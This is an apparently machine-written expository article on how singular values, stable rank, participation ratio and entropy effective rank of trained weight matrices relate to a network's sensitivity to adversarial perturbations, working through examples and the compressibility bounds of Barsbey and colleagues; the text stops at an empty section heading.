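# Spectral compressibility and dominant singular directions as sources of sensitivity in trained neural network weights

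## Singular values, input directions and what sensitivity means

A neural network consists mostly of weight matrices, which are grids of numbers learned in training. Each matrix turns one list of numbers into another, stretching some input directions more than others. Its singular values are the stretch factors along a particular set of perpendicular input directions. A matrix is spectrally compressible when a few of its singular values make up most of the sum of all of them.

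Engineers want weight matrices with only a few large singular values because they can be compressed. A layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs has four million weights. If 50 singular values account for nearly all of what the layer does, about 200,000 numbers can reproduce it closely, which cuts storage and arithmetic by a factor of about 20.

But a matrix like that also amplifies a few input directions far more than the rest, and an attacker could make the network fail by pushing an input along one of them. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, take as their motivating hypothesis that compressibility concentrates the energy of the weights in a few terms, and that the resulting "potent directions" give an attacker more effect for the same effort. Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Low-Rank Training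 via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints*, had already found that networks trained with low-rank weights (weights with only a few non-zero singular values) can lose robustness. They attributed this to singular values that grow very large to make up for the missing parameters. Findings in the wider literature are mixed, and Barsbey and colleagues list several papers that argue compression helps robustness.

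The failures at issue come from adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input that are chosen to make the network err and are often too small for a person to see. Random changes of the same size rarely cause errors. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that named adversarial examples, compares the two on a small classifier of handwritten digits. Adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made the classifier mislabel every training image, while Gaussian noise five times as large made it mislabel 5% of them.

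### One layer as a sum of stretches

A basic layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and then applies a nonlinearity to each number in the result, usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Convolutional layers, the standard kind in image networks, also fit this description, because a convolution is multiplication by a large matrix with many repeated entries (Pan and Mishra, 2021, *Fast Approximate Spectral Normalization for Robust Deep Neural Networks*).

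Any matrix, whatever its entries, is a sum of simple terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

This is the singular value decomposition. Each v is an input direction of length 1 (a right singular vector), each u is an output direction of length 1 (a left singular vector), and each σ is a singular value, with the largest first by convention. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. When W multiplies a perturbation a, each term picks out the part of a that lies along its v, stretches that part by σ and lays the result along u. Because the u's are perpendicular, Pythagoras's theorem gives the length of the whole response:

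‖Wa‖² = σ₁²(v₁·a)² + σ₂²(v₂·a)² + σ₃²(v₃·a)² + …

The gain is the length of the response divided by the length of the perturbation. Its maximum is σ₁, the spectral norm of the matrix, which it reaches when the perturbation lies along v₁. If σ₁ is much larger than most of the other singular values, v₁ is a dominant singular direction.

The matrix with rows (6, 8) and (0.8, −0.6) has singular values 10 and 1. The corresponding input directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), both of length 1. The matrix maps the first to (10, 0) and the second to (0, 1), so two perturbations of equal size produce responses of length 10 and length 1.

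In two dimensions, a random perturbation would be amplified nearly as much as the worst-case one, since it typically has a large component along both singular directions, but this is not true in high dimensions. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs, one singular value of 10 and 999 singular values of 1. A random direction has on average a thousandth of its squared length along v₁, so its mean squared gain is (100 + 999)/1,000, or about 1.1, and its typical gain is about 1.05. A perturbation aimed along v₁ is amplified by the full factor of 10. This difference could explain the digit experiment, but it doesn't prove that the digit classifier worked this way, because a gap between typical and worst-case gain can arise without a single dominant singular value.

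### Absolute and relative gain

The gain just defined is absolute: it compares the response to the perturbation and ignores the input that the perturbation changes. (Pan and Mishra call the same quantity a "relative error", which invites confusion.) But the matrix amplifies the input too. Savostianova and colleagues argue for a relative measure on the ground that models and data can take arbitrarily large or small values. Their ratio divides the relative change in the output by the relative change in the input:

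relative gain = (‖f(x + a) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖) ÷ (‖a‖ / ‖x‖)

Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025) use the same ratio in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* and call it relative sensitivity. For a single matrix, it simplifies to the gain of the perturbation a divided by the gain of the clean input x. It therefore depends as much on the direction of x as on the direction of a, as the example matrix shows.

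| Direction of the input x | Gain of the signal | Relative gain of a perturbation along v₁ | Relative gain of a perturbation along v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along v₁ | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 45° from v₁ | 7.1 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 80° from v₁ | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Along v₂ | 1 | 10 | 1 |

If the input lies along the dominant direction v₁, the matrix stretches it tenfold, just as it stretches the perturbation, so the relative gain is 1. In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that layers usually add), such a perturbation is harmless unless it is long enough to cancel the input. It only changes the input's length, which scales every score by the same factor and leaves the highest score highest. The relative gain reaches 10 only when the input has no component along v₁. This maximum, σ₁ divided by the smallest non-zero singular value, is the condition number of the matrix.

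In their account of the mechanism, Barsbey and colleagues take a perturbation a close to v₁ and conclude that its relative gain is much greater than 1, meaning that ‖Wa‖/‖Wx‖ is much greater than ‖a‖/‖x‖. That follows only if the clean image x has little of its length along v₁. This may well be true, but only measurement on real inputs can settle it. Training fits the weights to the data, so a dominant direction could also be one along which real images vary a great deal, and much of the perturbation's advantage would then vanish.

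### From gain to error

A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. An attack succeeds when it changes the scores enough to eliminate the margin.

Suppose the two outputs of the example matrix are the scores of two classes. An input of length 0.3 along v₁ gets scores of 3 and 0, and an input of length 3 along v₂ gets scores of 0 and 3, so both have a margin of 3. In both cases the shortest perturbation that makes the scores equal has length 0.30 and lies within six degrees of the line through v₁. The two inputs are therefore the same absolute distance from an error, but that distance is about the full length of the first input and a tenth of the length of the second.

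Gain and margin have to be read together. Doubling every weight in the last layer doubles the network's gain, but it doubles the margins as well, and no decision changes. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, make the converse point, that a large margin says nothing about robustness unless one also knows how fast the scores can change. They turn the pair into a guarantee. If L is an upper limit on the gain of the whole classifier, then no perturbation of Euclidean length below

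margin / (L√2)

can alter the prediction. The √2 allows for the worst split of the response, half of it lowering the winning score and half raising the rival's. With a margin of 3 and L = 10 the guaranteed distance is 0.21, a little short of the true 0.30.

A large response can also be harmless. If the later layers used only the second output of the example matrix, a perturbation along v₁ would still grow tenfold but would not change the answer.

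### Many layers: the Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

For a network with several layers, the Jacobian is the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes around a particular input. In a ReLU network, it is the product of every layer's weight matrix W and the diagonal matrix D that follows it. D has a 1 for each unit that is active at that input and a 0 for each unit that ReLU sets to zero. The Jacobian's largest singular value is the largest factor by which the network can scale a very small perturbation at that input.

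If a ReLU follows the example matrix W, the sensitivity depends on the input. At the input (1, 1), the matrix produces (14, 0.2), so both units are active and the Jacobian is W itself, with a largest gain of 10. At the input (1, −1), it produces (−2, 1.4), so the first unit is inactive, the row (6, 8) is replaced by zeros in the Jacobian, and the largest gain is 1. W still has the same dominant direction, but at this second input a perturbation along it has no effect on the output until its length exceeds 0.2 and the first unit becomes active.

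The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change, either over all inputs (the global constant) or in a neighbourhood of one input (a local constant). In the example, the global constant is 10 and the local constant around (1, −1) is 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that for a function with a single output, the smallest valid constant is the length of the steepest gradient anywhere in the domain; with several outputs, it is the largest singular value that the Jacobian reaches anywhere in the domain. Some networks have no global constant. In the attention layers of transformers, the networks behind language models, the input helps set the weights applied to it, and Brau and colleagues note that the gain therefore has no upper limit.

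Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is intractable, so researchers often multiply the spectral norms of its layers to get an upper bound. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) gives an upper bound for each of the eight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. These bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. The paper notes that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that any exist.

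### Attack budgets, attacks and robust accuracy

In attack experiments, a budget limits the size of the perturbation. An ℓ2 budget caps its Euclidean length, and an ℓ∞ (l-infinity) budget lets every pixel change by up to a fixed amount. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Barsbey and colleagues use budgets of 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞ on networks trained on attacked images. They use a quarter of those budgets on ordinary networks, because at larger budgets accuracy is too low to compare. One ordinary vision transformer, tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, had 11% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and 0% at 8/255.

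Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, as the ℓ∞ budget allows, gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Singular values describe ℓ2 gain and only loosely constrain what an ℓ∞ attack can do. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why, using a single row of n weights with average magnitude m. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε. Many small weights can together produce that response without any dominant singular value.

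Three attacks recur in the evidence, and all of them follow the gradient of the loss, the error measure that training minimises.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step that moves every pixel by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as a general test, takes many smaller steps and pulls the input back inside the budget after each one.
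- AutoPGD, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, sets its own step size, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far.

None of them computes a singular value decomposition. If their perturbations end up along dominant singular directions, the gradient has led them there.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack of a given size. It is an upper estimate because a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one missed. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models with a set of attacks built around AutoPGD, and robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10%. The robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) correctly classify between 27% and 64% of CIFAR-10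 images under attacks of size 8/255, compared with 82% to 94% of unaltered images.

### Three questions for the evidence

The algebra shows what a dominant singular direction would do if a network had one. It leaves open whether trained weights have such directions, whether their effects persist through the network, and whether they cause errors.

Inspecting the weights can show whether a few singular directions dominate, but the answer depends on which of several measures of effective rank one uses to quantify concentration.

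It is harder to establish that a perturbation stays amplified through later layers, because it has to leave one layer in a direction that the next layer also amplifies, a condition known as interlayer alignment. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives two reasons why measured gains fall below the theoretical limits: the direction that a layer amplifies most may be one that the previous layer cannot produce, and ReLU and pooling tend to shrink distances. The effect of direction can also depend on the size of the perturbation. In the language models that *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) examined, amplification through the layers broadly followed the order of the singular values for perturbations of size 0.1. At size 10⁻¹⁰, direction hardly mattered, and rounding errors could swamp the effect of the singular values.

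Showing that a dominant singular direction caused an error is harder than showing that an attack aligns with that direction or that the network amplifies the attack. Even when both are true, the error may be due more to a small margin or to weights that are large overall. Training that concentrates the singular values can also change both the margin and the overall size of the weights.

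## How the decay of singular values relates to effective rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. It is a poor measure of how concentrated the singular values are, because even the slightest noise in the weights makes zero singular values slightly positive. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with ten large singular values and 990 tiny ones has rank 1,000, and so does a matrix with 1,000 equal nonzero ones. Researchers therefore use effective ranks, which need not be whole numbers and fall as the singular values become more unequal. Several definitions are in use, and their values for the same matrix can differ by a factor of 100.

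Papers use "effective rank" for different quantities, so a reported value is hard to interpret without its formula. In *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli (2007) define it by a formula based on entropy, while *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses it for the participation ratio. In *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) note that "effective rank" and "numerical rank" are both alternative names for the stable rank. Rudelson and Vershynin used "numerical rank" in *Sampling from large matrices*, where the idea of stable rank originated.

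### Stable rank and the largest gain

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. It serves here as the scale of the matrix. The stable rank compares it with the spectral norm σ₁:

stable rank = (Frobenius norm)² / (spectral norm)² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank is the sum of the squared ratios of each singular value to the largest, σ₁. A value equal to σ₁ adds 1, a value half as large adds 1/4, and a value a tenth as large adds 1/100. The stable rank therefore lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it equals the rank when all the non-zero singular values are the same. The matrix with singular values 10 and 1 from the previous section has a stable rank of 1.01. Ipsen and Saibaba give the example of a matrix in which each singular value is half the one before.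 It has full rank, but its stable rank never exceeds 4/3.

Solving the definition for σ₁ gives an identity that holds for every non-zero matrix:

spectral norm = Frobenius norm / √(stable rank)

The spectral norm is the largest possible gain, so for a fixed Frobenius norm, the stable rank determines the top gain. Any matrix with a Frobenius norm of 10 and a stable rank of 4 has a top gain of 5, regardless of its other singular values. If the stable rank falls to 1 and the Frobenius norm stays at 10, the top gain doubles to 10. If training also halves the Frobenius norm, the top gain stays at 5. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the gain but not the stable rank, so the stable rank alone does not determine the absolute gain.

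The stable rank also determines how much more an attacker can change the output by choosing the direction of a perturbation instead of picking it at random. Averaged over random directions, the squared gain of a matrix with n inputs is the squared Frobenius norm divided by n. The top gain is therefore √(n / stable rank) times the typical gain. For the earlier layer with 1,000 inputs, one singular value of 10 and 999 singular values of 1, the stable rank is 1,099/100, or 10.99, and the top gain is 9.5 times the typical gain. This matches the ratio of the gains found before, 10 and 1.05.

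The word "stable" refers to small errors in the matrix. Suppose one adds an error matrix of rank r whose spectral norm is a fraction e of the original's. Ipsen and Saibaba prove that the new stable rank s′ satisfies

(√s − e√r) / (1 + e) ≤ √s′ ≤ (√s + e√r) / (1 − e)

where s is the old stable rank. If a matrix has a stable rank of 4 and the error has rank 1,000 and a relative size of 1%, the new stable rank lies between 2.8 and 5.5. The ordinary rank could jump from 4 to 1,000.

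Deleting a column can never raise the ordinary rank of a matrix, but it can greatly raise the stable rank. For example, a diagonal matrix with 999 diagonal entries of 1 and one of 10 has a stable rank of 10.99. Deleting the column that contains the 10 raises the stable rank to 999.

Multiplying one matrix by another can also change its stable rank greatly, which matters for networks because their layers multiply. Let the next matrix be diagonal too, with a 0.1 where the first has its 10 and ones elsewhere. The product is the identity matrix, whose stable rank is 1,000, so the second layer has cancelled the first layer's dominant direction. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying by an invertible matrix with condition number κ can raise or lower the stable rank by a factor of at most κ², which is 100 when κ = 10. The stable ranks of separate layers therefore do not determine the stable rank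 of the network's Jacobian.

### Participation ratio and entropy effective rank

The stable rank compares everything with the single largest singular value. The participation ratio takes more account of the others:

participation ratio = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)

Each squared singular value, divided by the sum of all the squared singular values, can be treated as the probability of drawing its singular direction. The participation ratio is then 1 divided by the chance that two independent draws give the same direction. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, that chance is 1/k, so the participation ratio is k.

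*Differential Functionalism* gives the participation ratio in the equivalent form r / (1 + s²/μ²), where r is the rank, and μ and s² are the mean and variance of the non-zero squared singular values. The more uneven these values are, the further the ratio falls below the rank. In studies of data, researchers usually calculate it from the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which take the place of the squared singular values. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) does this for the outputs of language models.

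Roy and Vetterli start from the singular values themselves, without squaring them. They divide each one by the sum of all of them to get a share p, and then take the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

entropy effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

Entropy is largest when all the shares are equal and zero when one share is 1, so the entropy effective rank also runs from 1 to the rank. Their example is a 4 × 4 matrix whose off-diagonal entries depend on a correlation ρ. At ρ = 0, its four singular values are equal and its entropy effective rank is 4. At ρ = 0.5, the singular values are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. The rank is still 4, but the entropy effective rank is 3.1 and the stable rank is 1.2.

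Roy and Vetterli justify the entropy formula through signal coding. They take random signals whose variances along a set of perpendicular directions equal the singular values. Using a theorem of Campbell's, they show that when many such signals are encoded jointly, the average number of significant coefficients per signal approaches the entropy effective rank. The entropy effective rank is therefore a natural measure of how much there is to store, but it has no comparable link to gain. Even for coding, one could argue for squaring the singular values first, because random inputs come out of the matrix with variances equal to those squares.

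### A power law worked through

Suppose a matrix has 1,000 singular values that follow the power law σᵢ = c·i⁻ᵃ, where the constant c makes the Frobenius norm 1. The exponent a sets the speed of decay. The singular values are all equal when a = 0. The hundredth is a tenth of the first when a = 0.5 and a hundredth of the first when a = 1.

| Measure | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
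| Participation ratio | 1,000 | 34 | 2.5 |
| Entropy effective rank | 1,000 | 787 | 180 |
| Condition number | 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Ten largest singular values as a share of the sum | 1% | 8% | 39% |
| Top gain | 0.032 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

In the middle column, a = 0.5, so the squared singular values before scaling are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and they sum to 7.49. The largest is 1, so the stable rank is also 7.49, and the identity gives a top gain of 1/√7.49, or 0.37. The fourth powers of the singular values are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. They sum to 1.64, so the participation ratio is 7.49²/1.64, or 34.

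The entropy measure gives the matrix with a = 0.5 an effective rank of nearly 800 out of 1,000. Its ten largest singular values hold only 8% of the sum, so few engineers would call it compressible. Yet its largest singular value is almost 12 times that of a matrix with equal singular values and the same Frobenius norm. Slow decay is therefore enough to produce a dominant singular direction in a matrix that is far from low rank.

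The stable rank also depends on the width of the layer. If the singular values follow the power law i⁻ᵃ, the first one is 1, so the stable rank is the sum of i⁻²ᵃ over all of them. As the layer gets wider and the sum gains terms, it approaches a finite limit if a is above 0.5 and otherwise grows without bound.

- At a = 0.25, going from 1,000 to 10,000 singular values raises the stable rank from 62 to 199.
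- At a = 0.5, the sum grows only with the logarithm of the width, and the stable rank rises from 7.5 to 9.8.
- At a = 1, the sum converges to π²/6, or about 1.64. The stable rank is already within a thousandth of that limit at 1,000 singular values.

When a is above 0.5, the extra singular values are so small that their squares add little to the squared Frobenius norm. They still raise the entropy effective rank, which at a = 1 grows from 180 to about 740 over the same tenfold increase in width. A wider layer can therefore have a much higher entropy effective rank but the same top gain relative to its Frobenius norm. The typical gain falls because the same Frobenius norm is spread over more input directions, so the ratio of top to typical gain rises from 25 to 78. Dividing the stable rank by the width to compare layers of different sizes would make the wider layer look ten times more concentrated,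 even though its singular values decay at the same rate.

A power law is only a convenient model of how singular values decay. A trained layer may instead have a few singular values well above the others, which are nearly equal.

### Why the measures disagree

Most of these measures belong to one family. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial on counting the independent dimensions in a dataset, sets them out as versions of Rényi entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy with an adjustable order t. If the shares p₁, p₂, … add up to 1, the effective number of dimensions of order t is

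(p₁ᵗ + p₂ᵗ + …)^(1/(1−t))

As t approaches 1, the effective rank of order t approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares. At t = 2, it equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. As t goes to infinity, it approaches 1 divided by the largest share. Raising t gives large shares more weight and never increases the effective rank.

Del Giudice applies the formula to the eigenvalues of covariance and correlation matrices. For a weight matrix, the shares are the squared singular values. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) shows that the participation ratio is then the measure of order 2 and the stable rank is the measure of infinite order. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) calls the measure of order 1 the soft rank and the participation ratio the hard rank. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024)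 uses Jensen's inequality to derive the inequality between these two ranks, and notes that they are equal when all the non-zero shares are equal.

The entropy effective rank of Roy and Vetterli has order 1, but it stands slightly outside this family because its shares are not squared. Squaring always makes unequal shares more unequal, so leaving it out pushes the result up further. The full ordering, part of which *ER-LoRA* (2025) states for weight matrices, is

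1 ≤ stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ entropy effective rank ≤ rank

Three changes account for the gap between 787 and 7.5 at a = 0.5. Squaring the singular values before taking the entropy reduces 787 to 180, moving from order 1 to order 2 reduces 180 to 34, and moving to infinite order reduces 34 to 7.5. Each change divides the result by four or five. At a = 1 the figures are 180, 5.1, 2.5 and 1.6, so nearly all of the gap comes from squaring. The 990 smallest singular values make up 61% of the sum of singular values at a = 1, but only 6% of the sum of their squares. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* similarly observes that, for covariance matrices, entropy is more sensitive to the tail and the two measures can diverge when the tail is heavy.

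Del Giudice recommends against using the measure of infinite order to describe data, because it discards everything except the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues (2, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1, 0) both score 2.00 on it, although the first list has two active dimensions and the second has three. The measure of order 1 gives 2.00 and 2.83. For top gain, this insensitivity is desirable, because the largest possible amplification at a given scale does not depend on how the remainder is distributed among the other singular values.

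### Compressibility and spread

Engineers who want to compress a layer ask a more direct question: how much is lost by keeping only the k largest singular values? Barsbey and colleagues build their definition on it. Let σ be the list of singular values, and let σ₍ₖ₎ be the same list with all but the k largest replaced by zeros. The list is (q, k, ε)-compressible if

‖σ − σ₍ₖ₎‖_q / ‖σ‖_q ≤ ε

The number q sets how the singular values are combined. With q = 1, the left-hand side is the sum of the discarded singular values divided by the sum of all of them. With q = 2, each sum is replaced by the square root of the sum of squares. A smaller ε means a more compressible matrix. Barsbey and colleagues apply the same definition to the sizes of a matrix's rows to measure how easily one can remove whole neurons.

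When k = 1 and q = 2, compressibility and stable rank carry the same information, because the smallest possible ε is √(1 − 1/stable rank). For larger k there is no such formula, because the error depends on the total size of the k retained singular values and not on how that total is divided among them.

To measure how unequal the k largest singular values are, Barsbey and colleagues add a second number, the spread β, defined by σₖ = (1 − β)σ₁. A spread of 0 means that the k largest singular values are equal, and a spread close to 1 means that the first is far larger than the k-th. They illustrate the difference with the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1). In each list, the entries add up to 14 and the two largest add up to 12.

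| Measure | (10, 2, 1, 1) | (6, 6, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-term error, q = 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Spread, k = 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Stable rank | 1.06 | 2.06 |
| Participation ratio | 1.12 | 2.11 |
| Entropy effective rank | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Top gain at Frobenius norm 1 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

When the two lists are used as singular values, the resulting matrices are equally compressible, but at the same scale the one with (10, 2, 1, 1) has a top gain nearly 40% higher. They are equally compressible only for q = 1. With q = 2, the errors are 0.137 and 0.164, because squaring gives the 10 more weight.

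A more compressible matrix can even be less sensitive. Barsbey and colleagues also compare (6, 1.5, 0.75, 0.75) with (4, 4, 0.057, 0.057), using q = 2 and k = 2. The second list is far more compressible, with an error of 0.014 against 0.169, and its spread is 0, against 0.75 for the first. If both matrices have a Frobenius norm of 1, the top gain is 0.71 for the second and 0.96 for the first. The two lists score the same on the PQ Index, another recent measure of sparsity. Anyone claiming that compressibility raises sensitivity therefore has to specify what happens to the spread and the scale. The theorem that Barsbey and colleagues prove includes both.

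A matrix with a low spread can still be vulnerable to attack. If its singular values are (6, 6, 1, 1), every input direction in the plane of the first two right singular vectors has the full gain of 6. This top gain is lower relative to the matrix's overall scale than it would be with a single dominant singular value, but an attacker has more directions that reach it.

### Equal singular values and a single spike

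Low rank and a dominant direction can each occur without the other. Two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, both with a Frobenius norm of 1, illustrate this. The flat low-rank matrix has 11 equal singular values and 989 zeros. The spiked matrix, like the layer used earlier, has one singular value ten times as large as each of the other 999, which are equal.

The flat and spiked matrices have stable ranks of 11 and 10.99, so the top gain is 0.30 in both. Almost every other measure differs between them. The participation ratio is 11 for the flat matrix and 110 for the spiked one, and the entropy effective ranks are 11 and 986, respectively. Keeping the 11 largest singular values reproduces the flat matrix exactly but discards 98% of the sum of the singular values in the spiked one.

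The spiked matrix has a dominant singular direction and is nearly incompressible. The flat matrix is highly compressible, but none of the 11 directions it uses stands out. Its top gain is high relative to its Frobenius norm only because those 11 directions hold all of the norm. If we fix the individual singular values instead of the Frobenius norm, low rank no longer raises the top gain. A matrix with 11 singular values of 1 has a top gain of 1, as does a full-rank matrix with 1,000 singular values of 1, although their Frobenius norms are 3.3 and 31.6. Whether low rank raises the gain therefore depends on what else stays constant, so researchers who reduce the rank in an experiment also have to report the scale of the weights.

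### Choosing a measure

Storing r singular values with their singular vectors takes about r(m + n) numbers for an m × n matrix, instead of mn. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix therefore takes less storage in this form only if r is below 500. If one kept as many singular values as the entropy effective rank, a matrix of this size whose singular values follow the power law with a = 1 would need 360,000 numbers instead of a million. With a = 0.5, it would need almost 1.6 million.

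A common rule of thumb is to keep enough singular values to reach a chosen share of the sum of their squares. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) lists this count among the effective ranks. Under the power law, reaching 90% takes 473 singular values at a = 0.5 but only 6 at a = 1, where the entropy effective rank is 180. Whether 6 or 180 is the better figure depends on how much the network relies on its weaker directions, which can't be determined by algebra alone.

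Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, tested this on a language model they had trained to have concentrated weights. Cutting the matrices to their entropy effective ranks preserved the model's quality, and cutting further damaged it sharply. They chose this measure over the stable rank because the stable rank can stay close to 1 when one singular value is much larger than the rest, even if the model still uses many other directions. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) uses both measures, averaged over a model's matrices, to predict the damage from compression, so the stable rank has some use for this purpose. But the sharp loss of quality below the entropy effective rank fits that measure's origin in coding.

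The spectral norm measures a matrix's absolute top gain, and the entropy effective rank cannot replace it. The stable rank helps explain why the spectral norm changed, because the spectral norm equals the Frobenius norm (scale) divided by the square root of the stable rank (shape). Scale and shape can vary separately. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared two small transformers with the same total weight norm and perfect test accuracy. The entropy effective rank of one attention matrix was 2.2 in one network and 96.8 in the other.

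Relative gain, which compares the amplification of a perturbation with that of the input, is harder to determine from the weights. For an invertible matrix, the condition number equals the maximum relative gain, but it depends on the smallest singular value as much as on the largest. A matrix with 999 singular values of 1 and one of 0.001 has a condition number of 1,000 and a stable rank of 999. It has one very weak direction and no dominant one. If the weak singular value falls to zero, the condition number drops from 1,000 to 1, because its definition covers only non-zero singular values. *MLoRA* (2026) therefore warns against interpreting the condition number without the rank.

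For a matrix with zero singular values, the condition number limits the relative gain only for inputs that lie entirely within the directions with nonzero singular values. The flat low-rank matrix has 11 nonzero singular values and a condition number of 1. A random input has only about 1% of its squared length in those 11 directions, so the matrix multiplies its length by about 0.03, while it multiplies a perturbation that lies within them by 0.30. The relative gain is about 9.5, the same as for the spiked matrix, whose condition number is 10. For inputs with no preferred direction, √(n / stable rank) is therefore a better guide than the condition number. Real images do have preferred directions, so neither number is a substitute for measuring the relative gain on them.

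## What the mathematics says about concentrated weights and sensitivity

For a single matrix, the Frobenius norm and the stable rank determine the top gain exactly, while compressibility only narrows it to a range. Barsbey and colleagues derive the limits of this range and extend the upper limit to whole networks. Each limit is the product of the Frobenius norm and a term for the spectrum's shape, because gain depends on the overall scale of the weights and compressibility does not.

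### Upper and lower bounds for one layer

Take an h × h matrix whose k largest singular values make up a share 1 − ε of the sum of all of them. Its spread is β, so σₖ = (1 − β)σ₁. The upper bound is

spectral norm ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) × √h/k × Frobenius norm

The proof has four steps.

1. None of the k largest singular values is smaller than σₖ, so their sum is at least kσₖ, which equals k(1 − β)σ₁.
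2. By the definition of ε, the same sum equals (1 − ε) times the sum of all the singular values.
3. It follows that σ₁ is at most (1 − ε)/(k(1 − β)) times the sum of all the singular values.
4. The sum of h non-negative numbers is at most √h times the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is the Frobenius norm. Substituting this into step 3 gives the bound.

The lower bound is

spectral norm ≥ √((1 − hε²)/k) × Frobenius norm

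Its proof bounds the sum of the squared singular values in two parts. The squares of the k largest singular values add up to at most kσ₁². The squares of the rest add up to at most the square of their sum, which is at most hε² times the squared Frobenius norm. Adding the two bounds and solving for σ₁ gives the result.

The four-value examples from the previous section, with k = 2, show how tight the bounds are.

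| | (10, 2, 1, 1) | (6, 6, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| True spectral norm | 10 | 6 |
| Upper bound | 44 | 7.4 |
| Frobenius norm | 10.3 | 8.6 |

For (10, 2, 1, 1), the upper bound is more than four times the true value. Step 1 replaces the sum 10 + 2 with 2 + 2, which loosens the bound by a factor of 3, and step 4 replaces the total of 14 with 20.6, which loosens it by a factor of about 1.5. The resulting bound is far above the Frobenius norm, which is an upper bound on the spectral norm of any matrix. Choosing k = 1 lowers the bound from 44 to 14.7 for the same matrix.

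Wide layers have this problem whenever they are strongly compressible. The theorem's upper bound exceeds the Frobenius norm if k(1 − β) is less than (1 − ε)√h, and √h is about 32 for a layer of width 1,000. For the flat low-rank matrix of the previous section, with 11 equal singular values and 989 zeros, the upper bound is 2.9 times the Frobenius norm, while the true spectral norm is 0.30 times the Frobenius norm.

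Barsbey and colleagues prove that more compressibility and more spread increase an upper bound on the spectral norm. They read the theorem as showing that the norm itself increases, but a matrix with a higher upper bound can have a lower norm. This happens, for example, with k = 3 and two matrices whose singular values are (10, 2, 1, 1) and (7, 7, 0.5, 0.5), both scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1. The second matrix is more compressible and has more spread, because its third singular value is so small. Its upper bound is 9.0, against 6.2 for the first, but its spectral norm is only 0.71, against 0.97.

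Only the lower bound can show that concentration forces the norm up, and it does so for exactly low-rank matrices. If only k singular values are non-zero, then ε = 0 and the top gain is at least the Frobenius norm divided by √k, a value the flat low-rank matrix attains. But the lower bound falls to zero once ε reaches 1/√h. In the 2,000-wide layers that Barsbey and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the k largest singular values would have to make up almost 98% of the sum for the bound to be positive.

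Few gradually decaying spectra meet that condition at a useful k. For 1,000 singular values following the power law with a = 1, k must reach about 790 before the lower bound exceeds zero. With the Frobenius norm fixed at 1, the bound never exceeds 0.032 for any k, whereas the true top gain is 0.78. The matrix has a strongly dominant direction, but the theorem cannot show this because the many small singular values still make up too much of the sum.

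### Perturbations measured by their largest pixel change

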